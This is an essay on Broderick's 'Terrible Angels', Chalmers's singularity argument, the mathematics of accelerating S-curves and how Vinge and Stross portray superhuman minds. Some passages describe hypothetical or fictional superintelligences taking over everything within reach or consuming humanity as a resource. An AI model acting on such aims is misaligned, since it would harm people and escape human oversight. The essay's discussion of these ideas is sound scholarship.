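# Damien Broderick's "Terrible Angels": the singularity in science fiction and philosophy

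## The essay, its author and the debate it joined

"Terrible Angels: The Singularity and Science Fiction" is an essay by the Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick (1944–2025). It appeared in 2012 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as one of 26 commentaries on the philosopher David Chalmers's paper about the future of machine intelligence. Broderick brought in science fiction, whose writers had been imagining minds greater than human ones for decades before many academic philosophers took an interest.

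In the wider of its two senses, *singularity* means a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so radical that human foresight fails. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

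In the narrow sense, the singularity is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence that occurs because each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual task. If humans could design such a machine, it could design a better one, and its successor could do the same. The expected result is superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of the ablest humans.

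Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses "singularity" only in what he considers its core sense, an intelligence explosion. He also describes a stricter sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose that human-level machines design new processors, and that processor speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series takes 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level in the same four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, which leaves room for a very large but finite rise in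 intelligence.

Broderick had been writing about the singularity for fifteen years when he joined this debate. His doctorate was on the semiotics of science and fiction, or how the two kinds of text make meaning. In 1997 he published *The Spike*, named after his own term for the singularity, and he revised it in 2001. SF Encyclopedia lists it as one of two non-fiction books on the theme. Its forecasts range from paint that changes colour on command to "Santa Claus machines" that could build almost anything from common materials. The Publishers Weekly review noted that Broderick admitted how doubtful otherwise sympathetic scientists already were about the idea. It also raised the concern that his vocabulary was too technical for the general reader.

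Broderick also used the idea in his novel *Transcension*, which starts from Vinge's singularity. One character is a murdered man who is revived about seventy years later and rules on the fate of humans, after society has handed its future to a godlike machine called the Aleph. A Kirkus reviewer thought the book pretentious and frequently brilliant. Two years after "Terrible Angels", Broderick co-edited *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), a collection on uploaded and machine minds that reprinted part of Chalmers's paper. He died in April 2025.

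Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, lists the essay at pages 20 to 41 of the double issue 19(1–2), which makes it the third-longest of the thirteen commentaries there. Twelve years earlier Broderick had published an essay with the two halves of the subtitle swapped, "Terrible Angels: Science Fiction and the Singularity". According to the entry *Terrible Angels* on the bibliographic site Author Wars, it appeared in *Histories of the Future*, a Palgrave collection of 2000. The later essay cannot be a plain reprint, because it mentions the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident of March 2011.

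### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers wanted to give an idea that had mostly lived on internet forums and in popular books a form that philosophers could attack. He therefore cut it into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He writes AI for artificial intelligence of at least average human level, AI+ for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he pictures as standing at least as far above the cleverest human as that human stands above a mouse. The argument then runs:

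1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line also carries the rider "absent defeaters".

The time spans are generous. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" combines one "before long" with two "soon afters", so it also means within centuries, perhaps with one more century added. Advocates had predicted much earlier dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He thought software was the bottleneck, so he had little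 faith in dates extrapolated from hardware trends.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Circumstances such as a nuclear war could do this. So could a lack of motivation, since people or their machines might lose interest, or might decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make his conclusion true by definition.

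The argument still has a weakness here, in how it treats resource shortages. A footnote in the 2010 paper leaves open whether a shortage of resources is a defeater or a sign that the capacity never existed. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to commentators, Chalmers listed resource limitations among the defeaters. On that reading, a world that never has enough computing power for superintelligence is not a counterexample to the argument.

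Chalmers's main support for the first premise is brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's inner processes close enough to reproduce its rough patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be AI. Some philosophers deny that any computer could do what a brain does. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose based this view on Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, and Hubert Dreyfus held it on other grounds. Chalmers answers that his argument does not require the artificial system to be an ordinary computer. If brains exploit unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build something that exploits them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. For this argument, Chalmers measures intelligence by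 behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

He also gives a timetable in the reply, which he calls a seat-of-the-pants estimate. He allows until the end of this century to simulate single cells and their connections well, another century for whatever further structure matters, and one more for a body and surroundings.

Chalmers's second support for the premise is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, so people should be able to produce it too, perhaps by artificial evolution. Two of the commentators, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examined a problem with this argument. Only creatures whose planet produced intelligence can ask how hard it is to produce, so we can infer little about the difficulty from its having evolved here. They partly rescued the argument, but Chalmers came to think that emulation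 should be the primary support for the premise.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method. If people reach human-level AI by a method they can improve, then improving it will give them AI+. The symposium's guest editor, Uziel Awret (2012), names direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution as candidates in his *Introduction*. He omits emulation, which leaves a gap in the argument because a faithful copy of a human brain is only about as clever as the original. A remark Chalmers makes to another critic, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, may help to close it. Once an emulation exists, researchers can easily experiment on it, and they could then develop the theory they lacked when they built it. The method only has to extend far enough to produce an AI cleverer than the cleverest human.

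The last premise introduces Good's recursion by assuming that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers stipulates that each generation of machines exceeds the last by at least a fixed positive amount, δ. After *n* generations the gain is at least *n*δ, which passes any level if *n* is large enough. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the increases might shrink exponentially. Gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition, since a fixed minimum gain rules out such a series.

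That is correct, but it still has to be shown that each machine can build a successor that improves on it by at least δ, and Chalmers concedes that a critic may question this. Aleksander did, arguing that growing intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. δ also doesn't determine how long a generation takes, so "within decades" needs separate support. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) has since argued at length that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis are undersupported. In the earlier working paper, Thorstad (2022) used the stronger word "implausible" and counted Chalmers's article among the defences that fail.

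### The symposium

The idea for the symposium came up at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers gave a talk on the singularity. At one of the parties that closed the conference, he and Awret agreed that the topic would suit a special issue. They planned to ask philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, cognitive scientists and biologists for commentaries, to which Chalmers would respond. Enough papers came in, some invited and some not, to fill two issues.

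The 26 papers had 28 authors. Chalmers counts nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers, and one each from fields such as economics, physics and psychiatry. He lists only two simply as writers, Broderick and Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence. He then sorts the papers by their attitude to the singularity in his own narrow sense.

| Attitude, as Chalmers reads it | Papers | Contributors |
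|---|---|---|
| Holds that a singularity is likely | 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Leans that way, or discusses it sympathetically | 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Shulman and Bostrom, Steinhart, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholeheartedly sceptical | 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

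This adds up to 25 because Chalmers does not place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. The tally is a poor guide to expert opinion, since the editor solicited many of the papers and Chalmers, whose argument they were discussing, did the sorting. He also puts "about" in front of several of the figures. A contributor could be counted among the eleven for treating the possibility sympathetically, so Broderick's inclusion does not mean he believes in an intelligence explosion.

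The sceptics had quite different doubts. By Chalmers's account, only three of the seven wholehearted ones, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, engaged his premises in detail. The economist Robin Hanson, whom he counts as a mild sceptic, accepted all three premises but complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence is growing anyway, with IQ scores rising by about three points a decade and culture developing as well. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but would fall far short of a gap like that between a human and a mouse. Without the time spans in Chalmers's argument, Hanson's slow growth would satisfy the conclusion as well as Good's recursion does.

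Chalmers also grouped the papers by subject. Twelve were mainly about whether a singularity or AI would happen, and another twelve were split evenly among how to handle a singularity, what it would be like, consciousness, and personal identity. The remaining two, Eric Steinhart's on theology and Broderick's on science fiction, connected the singularity to other fields. Chalmers calls these connections fascinating but answers both papers in a single paragraph. Awret's introduction follows the order of Chalmers's paper and discusses the commentaries along the way. That paper has no heading for science fiction, so Broderick appears only in the list of contributors and a footnote.

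Broderick starts with Vinge and the broad meaning of "singularity". Early in the essay, he says that if accelerating science and technology really were rushing people into a singularity, they would have no pattern from which to form reasoned expectations, a condition he calls "opacity".

Broderick shows little reverence for those who predicted accelerating technological change. One of them, the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, published an article called "Science Fiction is Too Conservative" in 1961 and another in 1985 saying that it still was. Broderick wrote to him in 1996 to ask for his current assessment. Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative, but did not address his own earlier projections, which Broderick describes as "wildly optimistic and erroneous".

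Chalmers's paragraph is the best guide to the fiction itself. The works Broderick discusses include John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) and stories by Vinge. Chalmers observes that most of the works are about greater-than-human intelligence without the recursion.

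## Accelerating change and the unpredictable future

Broderick bases his claim that the future will become opaque on the shape of technological change. He says technological time will be a series of S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, and that the series as a whole will speed up. He contrasts this with two images from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, time as an arrow and time as a cycle. Once the future is opaque, people won't be able to deplore the next Chernobyl or Fukushima in advance, presumably because they won't know what kind of thing will go wrong. Broderick calls the singularity the Spike, after the nearly vertical rise in a graph of progress against time.

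In the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, a quantity *A* with a ceiling *K* grows at the rate *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*), where *k* is a constant. While *A* is small compared with *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when *A* reaches half of *K*, then slows toward zero. It is therefore very hard for someone low on the curve to tell from the data where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

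In this passage, Broderick claims both that change keeps accelerating and that nobody can foresee the result. Chalmers records a loose definition of "singularity" that connects the two ideas in the same way, in which ever faster technological change "leads to" unpredictable consequences. That connection needs an argument, which depends partly on what kind of acceleration a stack of S-curves can produce.

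### How fast a stack of curves can climb

Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years, and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before. The ceiling then rises exponentially, by about 26% a year. After a century it is ten billion times as high as at the start, but it never becomes infinite.

If the second technology arrives ten years after the first, and each later gap is half the one before it, the whole infinite series takes 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years. About a week is left after ten more arrivals, and about ten minutes are left after twenty. The number of arrivals passes every finite number before the twenty years are up, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

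The gaps can keep shrinking without the curve ever becoming vertical. For example, if they last ten years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, their sum grows without limit. The table gives the number of years before a technology with each ceiling arrives.

| Gaps in years | 10 times the first ceiling | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10 billion times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 … | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 | never |
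| 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ … | 10 | 15 | 18.3 | 29.3 | never |
| 10, 5, 2½, 1¼ … | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 19.98 | 20 |

An observer in year 15 would have identical records for the last two rows, although one reaches infinity five years later and the other never does.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the general rule for growth that comes in steps. The quantity reaches infinity by a finite date only if the gaps between steps add up to a finite time and the steps themselves add up to infinity. The size of each step matters little. If every new technology raised the ceiling by the same fixed amount, instead of tenfold, gaps that halved each time would still take it to infinity in 20 years, while a millionfold rise every decade would never do so. The paper also shows that no finite stretch of data can reveal which kind of growth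 is under way unless one already knows the form of the curve.

Chalmers's series, in which infinitely many generations of machines fit into four years, is the same sum starting from two years instead of ten. But his gaps halve because the designers are themselves machines and run twice as fast after every doubling. The idea of one technology replacing another doesn't imply that the gaps will halve. A stack of S-curves is compatible with any of the three rows, and with gaps that lengthen.

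Physics rules out the literal infinity, as Chalmers accepts, and the gaps would probably stop shrinking long before they reached physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that some improvements to AI, such as a successor to the most advanced chip-printing process, take decades, while a better method for a model's main training run takes months. If no gap in the halving series could be shorter than a month, the series would reach that minimum at the eighth gap. From then on the ceiling would rise tenfold every month, which is exponential growth again. Once the technologies had no room left to improve, the entire stack would form one large S-curve.

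This may weaken the idea of a singularity less than it seems to. In his notes, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) wrote that nothing need become infinite. He used "singularity" to mean a point where the rules change profoundly and what follows is harder to predict than earlier advances were. A tenfold rise every month would be enough for that if fast change is what makes the future hard to predict.

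### From acceleration to opacity

Speed alone does not make the future unpredictable. Anyone who knew the gaps in the worked example could date every new ceiling up to year 20. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) noticed that people who talk about the singularity often hold both the accelerating-change view and Vinge's view without seeing the conflict. The strong form of the accelerating-change view is that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. The strong form of Vinge's view is that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. A forecaster who extends today's computing trend to 2099 has to give up one of these views.

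Acceleration does magnify mistakes. If a forecaster puts the gap in the steady series at ten years when it is really twelve, the forecast ceiling is 46 times too high after a century. When the gaps shrink, the date at which the curve goes vertical depends heavily on how fast they shrink. If each gap is 50% of the last, the curve goes vertical in 20 years; if it is 90%, that takes a century.

In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) reports a different argument from Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert. Clemmensen argues that most of the change needed to bring about a singularity will come in the last year before it, so it is illogical to name the date ten years ahead. Broderick found this persuasive, though he thought Clemmensen's own date (before May 2006) preposterous. But change can come late and still be foreseeable. A bank can calculate the interest on a long deposit on the first day,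 even though most of it arrives near the end.

He had a better argument about the content of change rather than its amount. He wrote in the same book that nobody can guess what a physicist will come up with in the laboratory in ten years, let alone forty. Broderick (2002) put the point more exactly in a mailing-list exchange about the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, writing that the farther ahead people look, the harder it is to know which technologies will take off. The futurist FM-2030's 1973 predictions illustrate this. He foresaw faxes, satellite phones and something like the internet, but he also predicted that hypersonic airliners would cross the planet in under forty minutes by the late 1980s.

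This ignorance exists at any pace of change, so acceleration can't be its cause, though it does bring the ignorance closer. If forty years' worth of discoveries arrive in four, the horizon past which people cannot guess what the discoveries will be is a tenth as far away. The stacked curves seem to support, at most, the claim that this horizon moves nearer as change speeds up, and people can still foresee some of what comes before it.

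Vinge based most of his case for unpredictability on superhuman intelligence. Vinge (1993) wrote that it was for him the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He set aside the mathematician John von Neumann's earlier use of the word because von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Broderick leaves out superhuman intelligence when he credits Vinge with the idea that accelerating technology is rushing people into a singularity. Broderick's earlier book included it, with the future starting to become completely opaque when a human-level machine takes charge of its own development.

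Even if the future includes superhuman minds, it is hard to defend the claim that it is completely unpredictable. In *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a set of replies from 1998, one contributor treated a near-vertical rise, superintelligence and unpredictability as separate claims, and doubted the third even if the first two proved true. The contributor argued that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light and arrange matter to suit its values. Its makers could influence those values, so knowing their aims would reveal something about the outcome. This assumes that the makers build what they intended, and the contributor admitted they might not. The contributor also made a practical objection that does not depend on this assumption, which is that if people could know nothing about the world after a singularity, they would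 have no reason to try to steer towards a good one.

In the same collection, Robin Hanson saw the view ahead fading into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", not ending at a wall. Broderick's contribution is closer to Hanson's than his 2012 essay might suggest. He explained there that Vinge meant only a barrier to *confident* anticipation, and he thought that game theory and the laws of physics might still offer guidance beyond it. This version withstands the objections, but the 2012 essay's claim that no pattern of reasoned expectation remains goes further than the curves can justify.

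### Heinlein's graph and Stine's asymptotes

Two science fiction writers had already tried to predict the future from a rising curve. In "Where To?", published in the magazine *Galaxy* in February 1952, Heinlein compared his own time with 1900, drew a curve of human achievement that climbed ever more steeply, and made predictions for the year 2000. Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!* notes that the graph has no numbers, so no later measurement could contradict it.

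Heinlein correctly predicted the pocket telephone, but he wrongly expected people to live on the Moon, travel through the solar system and use personal flying vehicles. He also wrongly expected a cure for cancer and the discovery of intelligent life on Mars. He did far better with a list of things that would *not* exist by 2000, including time travel, faster-than-light travel and a permanent end to war. Physics helped him rule out some of these. Another of the 1998 contributors recommended the same method of starting with what cannot happen when thinking about a world run by superintelligent machines.

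The graph owes much of its shape to its starting date. Observational Epidemiology's blog post *We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018) notes that 1900 came at the end of a huge burst of invention, which would have spoiled the curve had Heinlein begun a couple of decades earlier. It is also hard to find steady acceleration from decade to decade between 1900 and 1940. The post argues that several steep S-curves happened to cluster after the Second World War, and that people living through them mistook the cluster for an exponential. They also tended to treat the two wars and the Depression as anomalies, and so left out periods that didn't fit the curve.

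G. Harry Stine went much further in his 1961 article. A mailing-list post (Gregory Sullivan, 1996, in *PREDICTION*) preserves several of his forecasts. Stine plotted the speed of vehicles over time and concluded that crewed ones would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He thought life expectancy was rising so fast that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He also predicted that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the Sun generates, and that early in the twenty-first century Earth would have no room left. He rejected the possibility that famine or mass destruction would flatten the population curve, because his other curves seemed to rule them out.

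In a passage from *The Spike* that he posted to the same list, Broderick (1997) called Stine's curves "totally bogus" because they joined four or five quite different historical developments as if one process had produced them all. He compared them to athletics records, which fall year after year without implying that someone will eventually run a mile in a tenth of a second. He also calculated the energy needed just to approach the speed of light, and found that a 100-ton ship at 99.99% of that speed would carry more than 220 million megatons. The relativistic formula gives about 150 million, which still supports his objection.

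According to *Shaping the future*, the top speed of human travel rose slowly at first, gained fastest between 1920 and 1950, and tapered off after 1970. This is an S-curve, and Stine extended it to infinity after its steepest part had already passed.

Broderick (1996) called the forecasts "absurd hyper-predictions", but suggested that aspects of a plausible future might resemble them, given perhaps another 50 or 100 years. Medicine might conceivably do in 2080 what it could not do in 2000, but another century would not make infinite speed any more plausible. Allowing more time also makes the forecasts much harder to refute, since a missed date then counts only as a delay. Even a 1996 set of forecasts from British Telecommunications that Broderick described as modest wrongly expected the average western lifespan to reach 100 years by 2020.

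### Whether the curve has already flattened

In an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine, the science fiction writer Terry Bisson argued that the singularity was over. He held that the curve of technological change began with print some 500 years ago, shot upwards around 1900 and has since flattened. His evidence was his mother's life. She was born in a Kentucky river town thirty miles from the nearest city, an overnight trip by steamboat that people took once a year. She later flew to his wedding in New York in three hours, and shortly before her death she took a telephone call from Thailand. Bisson thought later inventions only refined what she had already seen. In his view, the Saturn V rocket was implicit in the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and the iPod in the wind-up gramophone.

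This is hard to fault as a description of transport, but it is weaker on computers. Bisson said they would only ever tell people what they had been told to say. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a 2022 case in which researchers used AI to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices without giving it the answer.

Broderick's picture already includes a general reply, which is that each curve flattens but another continues the growth. *The Spike* attributes the idea to a 1995 lecture in which Vinge described successful technologies as sums of many component technologies, each of which levels off. On this view, Bisson mistook the flattening of one curve for the end of overall growth.

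The reply depends on a successor technology existing and arriving in time. This happened several times with speed, as railways overtook horses, aircraft overtook railways, and jets overtook propellers. Then for half a century nothing comparable reached ordinary travellers. The reply also depends on the curves measuring the same thing. If computing takes over when transport stalls, the combined curve keeps rising only because somebody has changed what it measures. A contributor to the 1998 replies had watched forecasters do this. They plotted population until it slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed, and each time all of history seemed to lead up to the quantity then in fashion. He also recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

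A runaway also requires the gaps between improvements to keep shrinking. Hanson saw reason to expect them to grow instead, because people make the easiest improvements first and later ones take more effort. For decades, he noted, computers had made engineers more capable, but their task had also become harder, so Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up.

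In the 2001 edition of *The Spike*, Broderick's case for the singularity is more cautious than the book's title suggests. He admitted that an exponential is simply the next curve to try after a straight line, and that extending any curve into the future comes down to "guesswork and faith". He proposed a "bogosity" scale on which established science scores 0 and the flat Earth scores 10, and gave the rising curve towards the singularity a provisional 5. In the curve's favour, he argued that market pressure leads companies to fund many lines of research at once, so somebody is likely to find the next step, "assuming there is one".

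Broderick also offered a measurement, the size of the largest known prime number. The record stood at 79 digits in 1951 and 378,632 in September 1996. In 1997 forecasters expected a million-digit prime within a decade; the record reached 909,525 digits in January 1998 and passed two million in June 1999. Broderick took this as a sign that Moore's law was holding. But he also credited the latest records to a project that let anyone with a computer join the search. Records set by adding machines are weak evidence of how fast each machine was improving. They support his stacked curves better than they support Moore's law, because a new way of organising the work had raised the limit.

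Vinge's 1993 forecast also rested on hardware trends, but he added that if superhuman intelligence was not coming, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required. The thirty years he had allowed ran out in 2023, and his wider window closes in 2030. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by August 2026 researchers had used AI to find better training algorithms, help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them step by step, and leading companies were talking of handing over more and more of the work of building each successor. So the automation that Vinge thought might prove impossible has begun, but it may not keep shortening the gaps between advances indefinitely. If AI made research ten times faster and then kept it at that speed, each year would bring a decade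 of progress, which the paper treats as dangerous enough, but the shape of the curve would not change. The paper therefore suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report how long each generation of their systems takes to produce.

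## Superhuman minds as Rilke's angels

Broderick's title, "Terrible Angels", refers to the minds people might meet beyond the singularity, whereas his term "opacity" concerns what they can forecast. The title comes from the *Duino Elegies*, a cycle of ten poems by the Austrian poet Rainer Maria Rilke. According to Pistelli's *Rainer Maria Rilke, Duino Elegies* (2021), the first line came to Rilke in 1912 on the battlements of Duino Castle, where he was a princess's guest. He finished the cycle ten years later.

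The first elegy opens with a speaker wondering who among the angels would hear him if he cried out. Even if one pressed him to its heart, its overwhelming existence would consume him. In the translation quoted in Zenpundit's *The remaking of angels, their rank and sweep*, beauty is "nothing but the beginning of terror", and people are in awe of it because it "serenely disdains to annihilate us". Every angel is therefore terrifying, or "terrible", as Rilke's word *schrecklich* can also be translated.

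An embrace is usually a sign of affection, and the angel's embrace kills only because the angel is so much stronger. If superhuman minds are like that, one could ruin people without malice, perhaps while trying to help. No one could keep the beauty and remove the terror, because both come from the same power. A mind that could redesign the human body to cure every disease could also design a new disease.

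Vinge usually compared the relation between superhuman minds and humans to the relation between humans and animals. In 1993 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. In an interview with the science fiction magazine *Lightspeed*, he said that Mark Twain would need only a day or two to understand the twenty-first century, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. These comparisons are useful because people know how humans treat animals. Vinge drew on this when he suggested that extinction might not be the scariest outcome, since minds of roughly human ability could survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing nothing but processing signals.

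The image of the angel also conveys attraction to superhuman minds. Rilke's speaker wants an angel to hear him, and Vinge imagined a universe full of benevolent gods and admitted that he might wish to become one. But nobody has observed how angels treat people, so the comparison is not evidence of how superhuman minds would behave.

People might be unable to predict what a superhuman mind will do, to grasp its reasons even after it has acted, or to know its aims. A beginner playing chess against a strong program cannot predict its moves and often cannot see the point of them afterwards. But the beginner knows that the program's goal is to win, and can safely predict that it will. A cat, by contrast, may learn to predict that its owner will leave at eight every morning without having any idea what a job is. Writers who portray superhuman minds have to decide which of these kinds of ignorance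 their human characters will have.

### The story Campbell would not buy

In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge set out to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he described the plot to his younger sister, who thought it sounded dull except for the chimpanzee the researchers first tested the device on. He wrote about the chimpanzee instead, and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero" until he was famous.

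John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story and published it in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!" When Vinge later tried to sell him a story about a human with amplified intelligence, Campbell turned it down, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Surgery has given the chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, roughly human intelligence, and a wireless link connects his brain to a database. He accidentally gains access to all the US government's files and realises that knowing them is a crime. He escapes through a maze of tunnels using secret passwords he has just "remembered". When he looks at a vehicle, its maintenance manual comes to mind whether he wants it or not, and when he calls up the wrong report, the information overwhelms him and he screams. His memory is superhuman, but he packs a typewriter and a spare pair of Bermuda shorts, and he reasons and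 worries much as a bright child would, so readers can follow him. A human with the same link would start at the readers' level and move beyond it.

Campbell's verdict was too broad if he meant every kind of amplified intelligence. Daniel Keyes had already published "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), whose narrator, a man with an intellectual disability, becomes a genius after an operation. Keyes stayed within the range of human ability, but writers can go somewhat beyond it. They can report that a character has proved a theorem without proving it themselves, or spend a month writing an answer that the character gives in a second.

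The extra time lets a writer portray what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, but not "strong superhumanity", in which the quality of thought is different. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. A writer trying to narrate a strongly superhuman mind from the inside is in the dog's position, and this was probably the story Campbell thought nobody could write.

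By 1993 Vinge thought all of science fiction had run into the problem. He wrote that science fiction writers had perhaps felt the "first concrete impact" of the singularity, because they were trying to tell specific stories about what technology might do. They could once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future, and even empires spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a posthuman age. These were some writers' expectations rather than evidence of what will happen, and a writer who rejects the singularity doesn't face the difficulty. *A Finite Future* (2011), for instance, calls the idea "completely kooky" but praises the fictional universe that Vinge built to get around it.

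The singularity also gave writers back the limitless possibilities that science fiction had enjoyed in the middle of the twentieth century, as Crooked Timber's *Draft Hugos preview* (2005) points out. But if the new minds are by hypothesis unimaginable, a writer who wants human characters has to invent a way for the two to coexist. In a later version of his essay, Vinge wrote that his colleagues had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for keeping them away from the plot. One trick, which he described to Blaschke in the interview *Vernor Vinge*, is a disaster so large that it sets technology back to a level the writer can describe.

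### Keeping the minds offstage

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skips the Singularity. Its characters travel into the future inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stands still. A few hundred people who were in bobbles during the twenty-third century come out to find that everyone else has vanished. Fifty million years later they are still arguing over whether the rest of humanity was killed by aliens, destroyed itself, or turned into something greater. The plot is a murder mystery, which the detective can solve because the murderer is human. Someone has sabotaged a group's jump into the future so that one woman is left outside, where she lives out her life alone.

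If superhuman minds did arise, the survivors know only that they are gone. They can't work out why, or what those minds wanted, and the empty planet is as consistent with a kind angel as with a terrible one. Vinge never has to write dialogue for such a mind, but he also gives his characters no reason to fear or admire it.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge put superhuman minds back into the plot but confined them to one part of the galaxy. The laws of nature in the novel vary by region. Even human-level intelligence is impossible in the Unthinking Depths, near the centre. Farther out is the Slow Zone, which contains Earth and allows human minds but no travel faster than light. The next region, the Beyond, allows such travel, but superhuman intelligence is possible only in the outermost region, the Transcend, whose inhabitants are known as Powers. Vinge told Lightspeed that without these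 regions he could have achieved this only as a progression in time, with different things becoming possible as technology improved. His characters can therefore approach the singularity by flying outwards and escape it by turning back.

In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), Vinge called the Zones "just a fiction to make these stories possible", so he wasn't offering them as a prediction. They also solve a different problem from Campbell's. The Zones explain why there are still characters with human-level minds to write about, but Vinge still has to give the Powers something to do.

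The villain is a Power that wakes after five billion years. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, it destroys or absorbs millions of civilisations while several parties race to find a Countermeasure. The characters call the study of Powers "applied theology". They cannot foresee the villain's moves or understand its methods and reasons, but they have a good idea of its aim, which is to take over everything it can reach. The plot depends on this, since nobody would race to stop a mind whose purposes were a complete mystery.

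Vinge used the method of "Bookworm, Run!" again for the Tines, the kind of mind that readers come to know best. The Tines are doglike animals that think only in small packs, and each pack forms one person of about human intelligence. Vinge told Lightspeed that this gave him a lot of leverage, because readers already know how dogs behave alone and in groups. He could show a pack's mind being assembled from parts simpler than a human mind, which no writer can do with a Power.

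### Minds that talk to people

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of the Macx family before, during and after a singularity. Vinge called the novel "probably the most courageous walkthrough" in fiction. He also recalled Stross saying that once the story reached the 2070s, it was no longer a serious claim about what a world after the singularity would be like.

By then the inner planets have been taken apart to build a vast computer around the Sun. The humans, who live in cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere, call the minds inside the computer the Vile Offspring. These minds trade in a system called Economics 2.0, which Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) quotes with delight. It seems to replace money with an "insanely baroque" framework based on the traders' desires and experiences, and people who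 join may end up as its currency. Stross uses familiar financial and programming terms, so readers get a rough idea of what Economics 2.0 does but can tell that they have not understood it.

The humans don't understand why the Vile Offspring act as they do, but they can predict that staying nearby will be fatal, and some campaign to leave the solar system. This is the closest any of these novels comes to Rilke's angel, because the danger does not depend on hatred. In a 2013 blog post, Stross described it as competition so extreme that merely human beings can no longer take part and become "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource", like the dodo.

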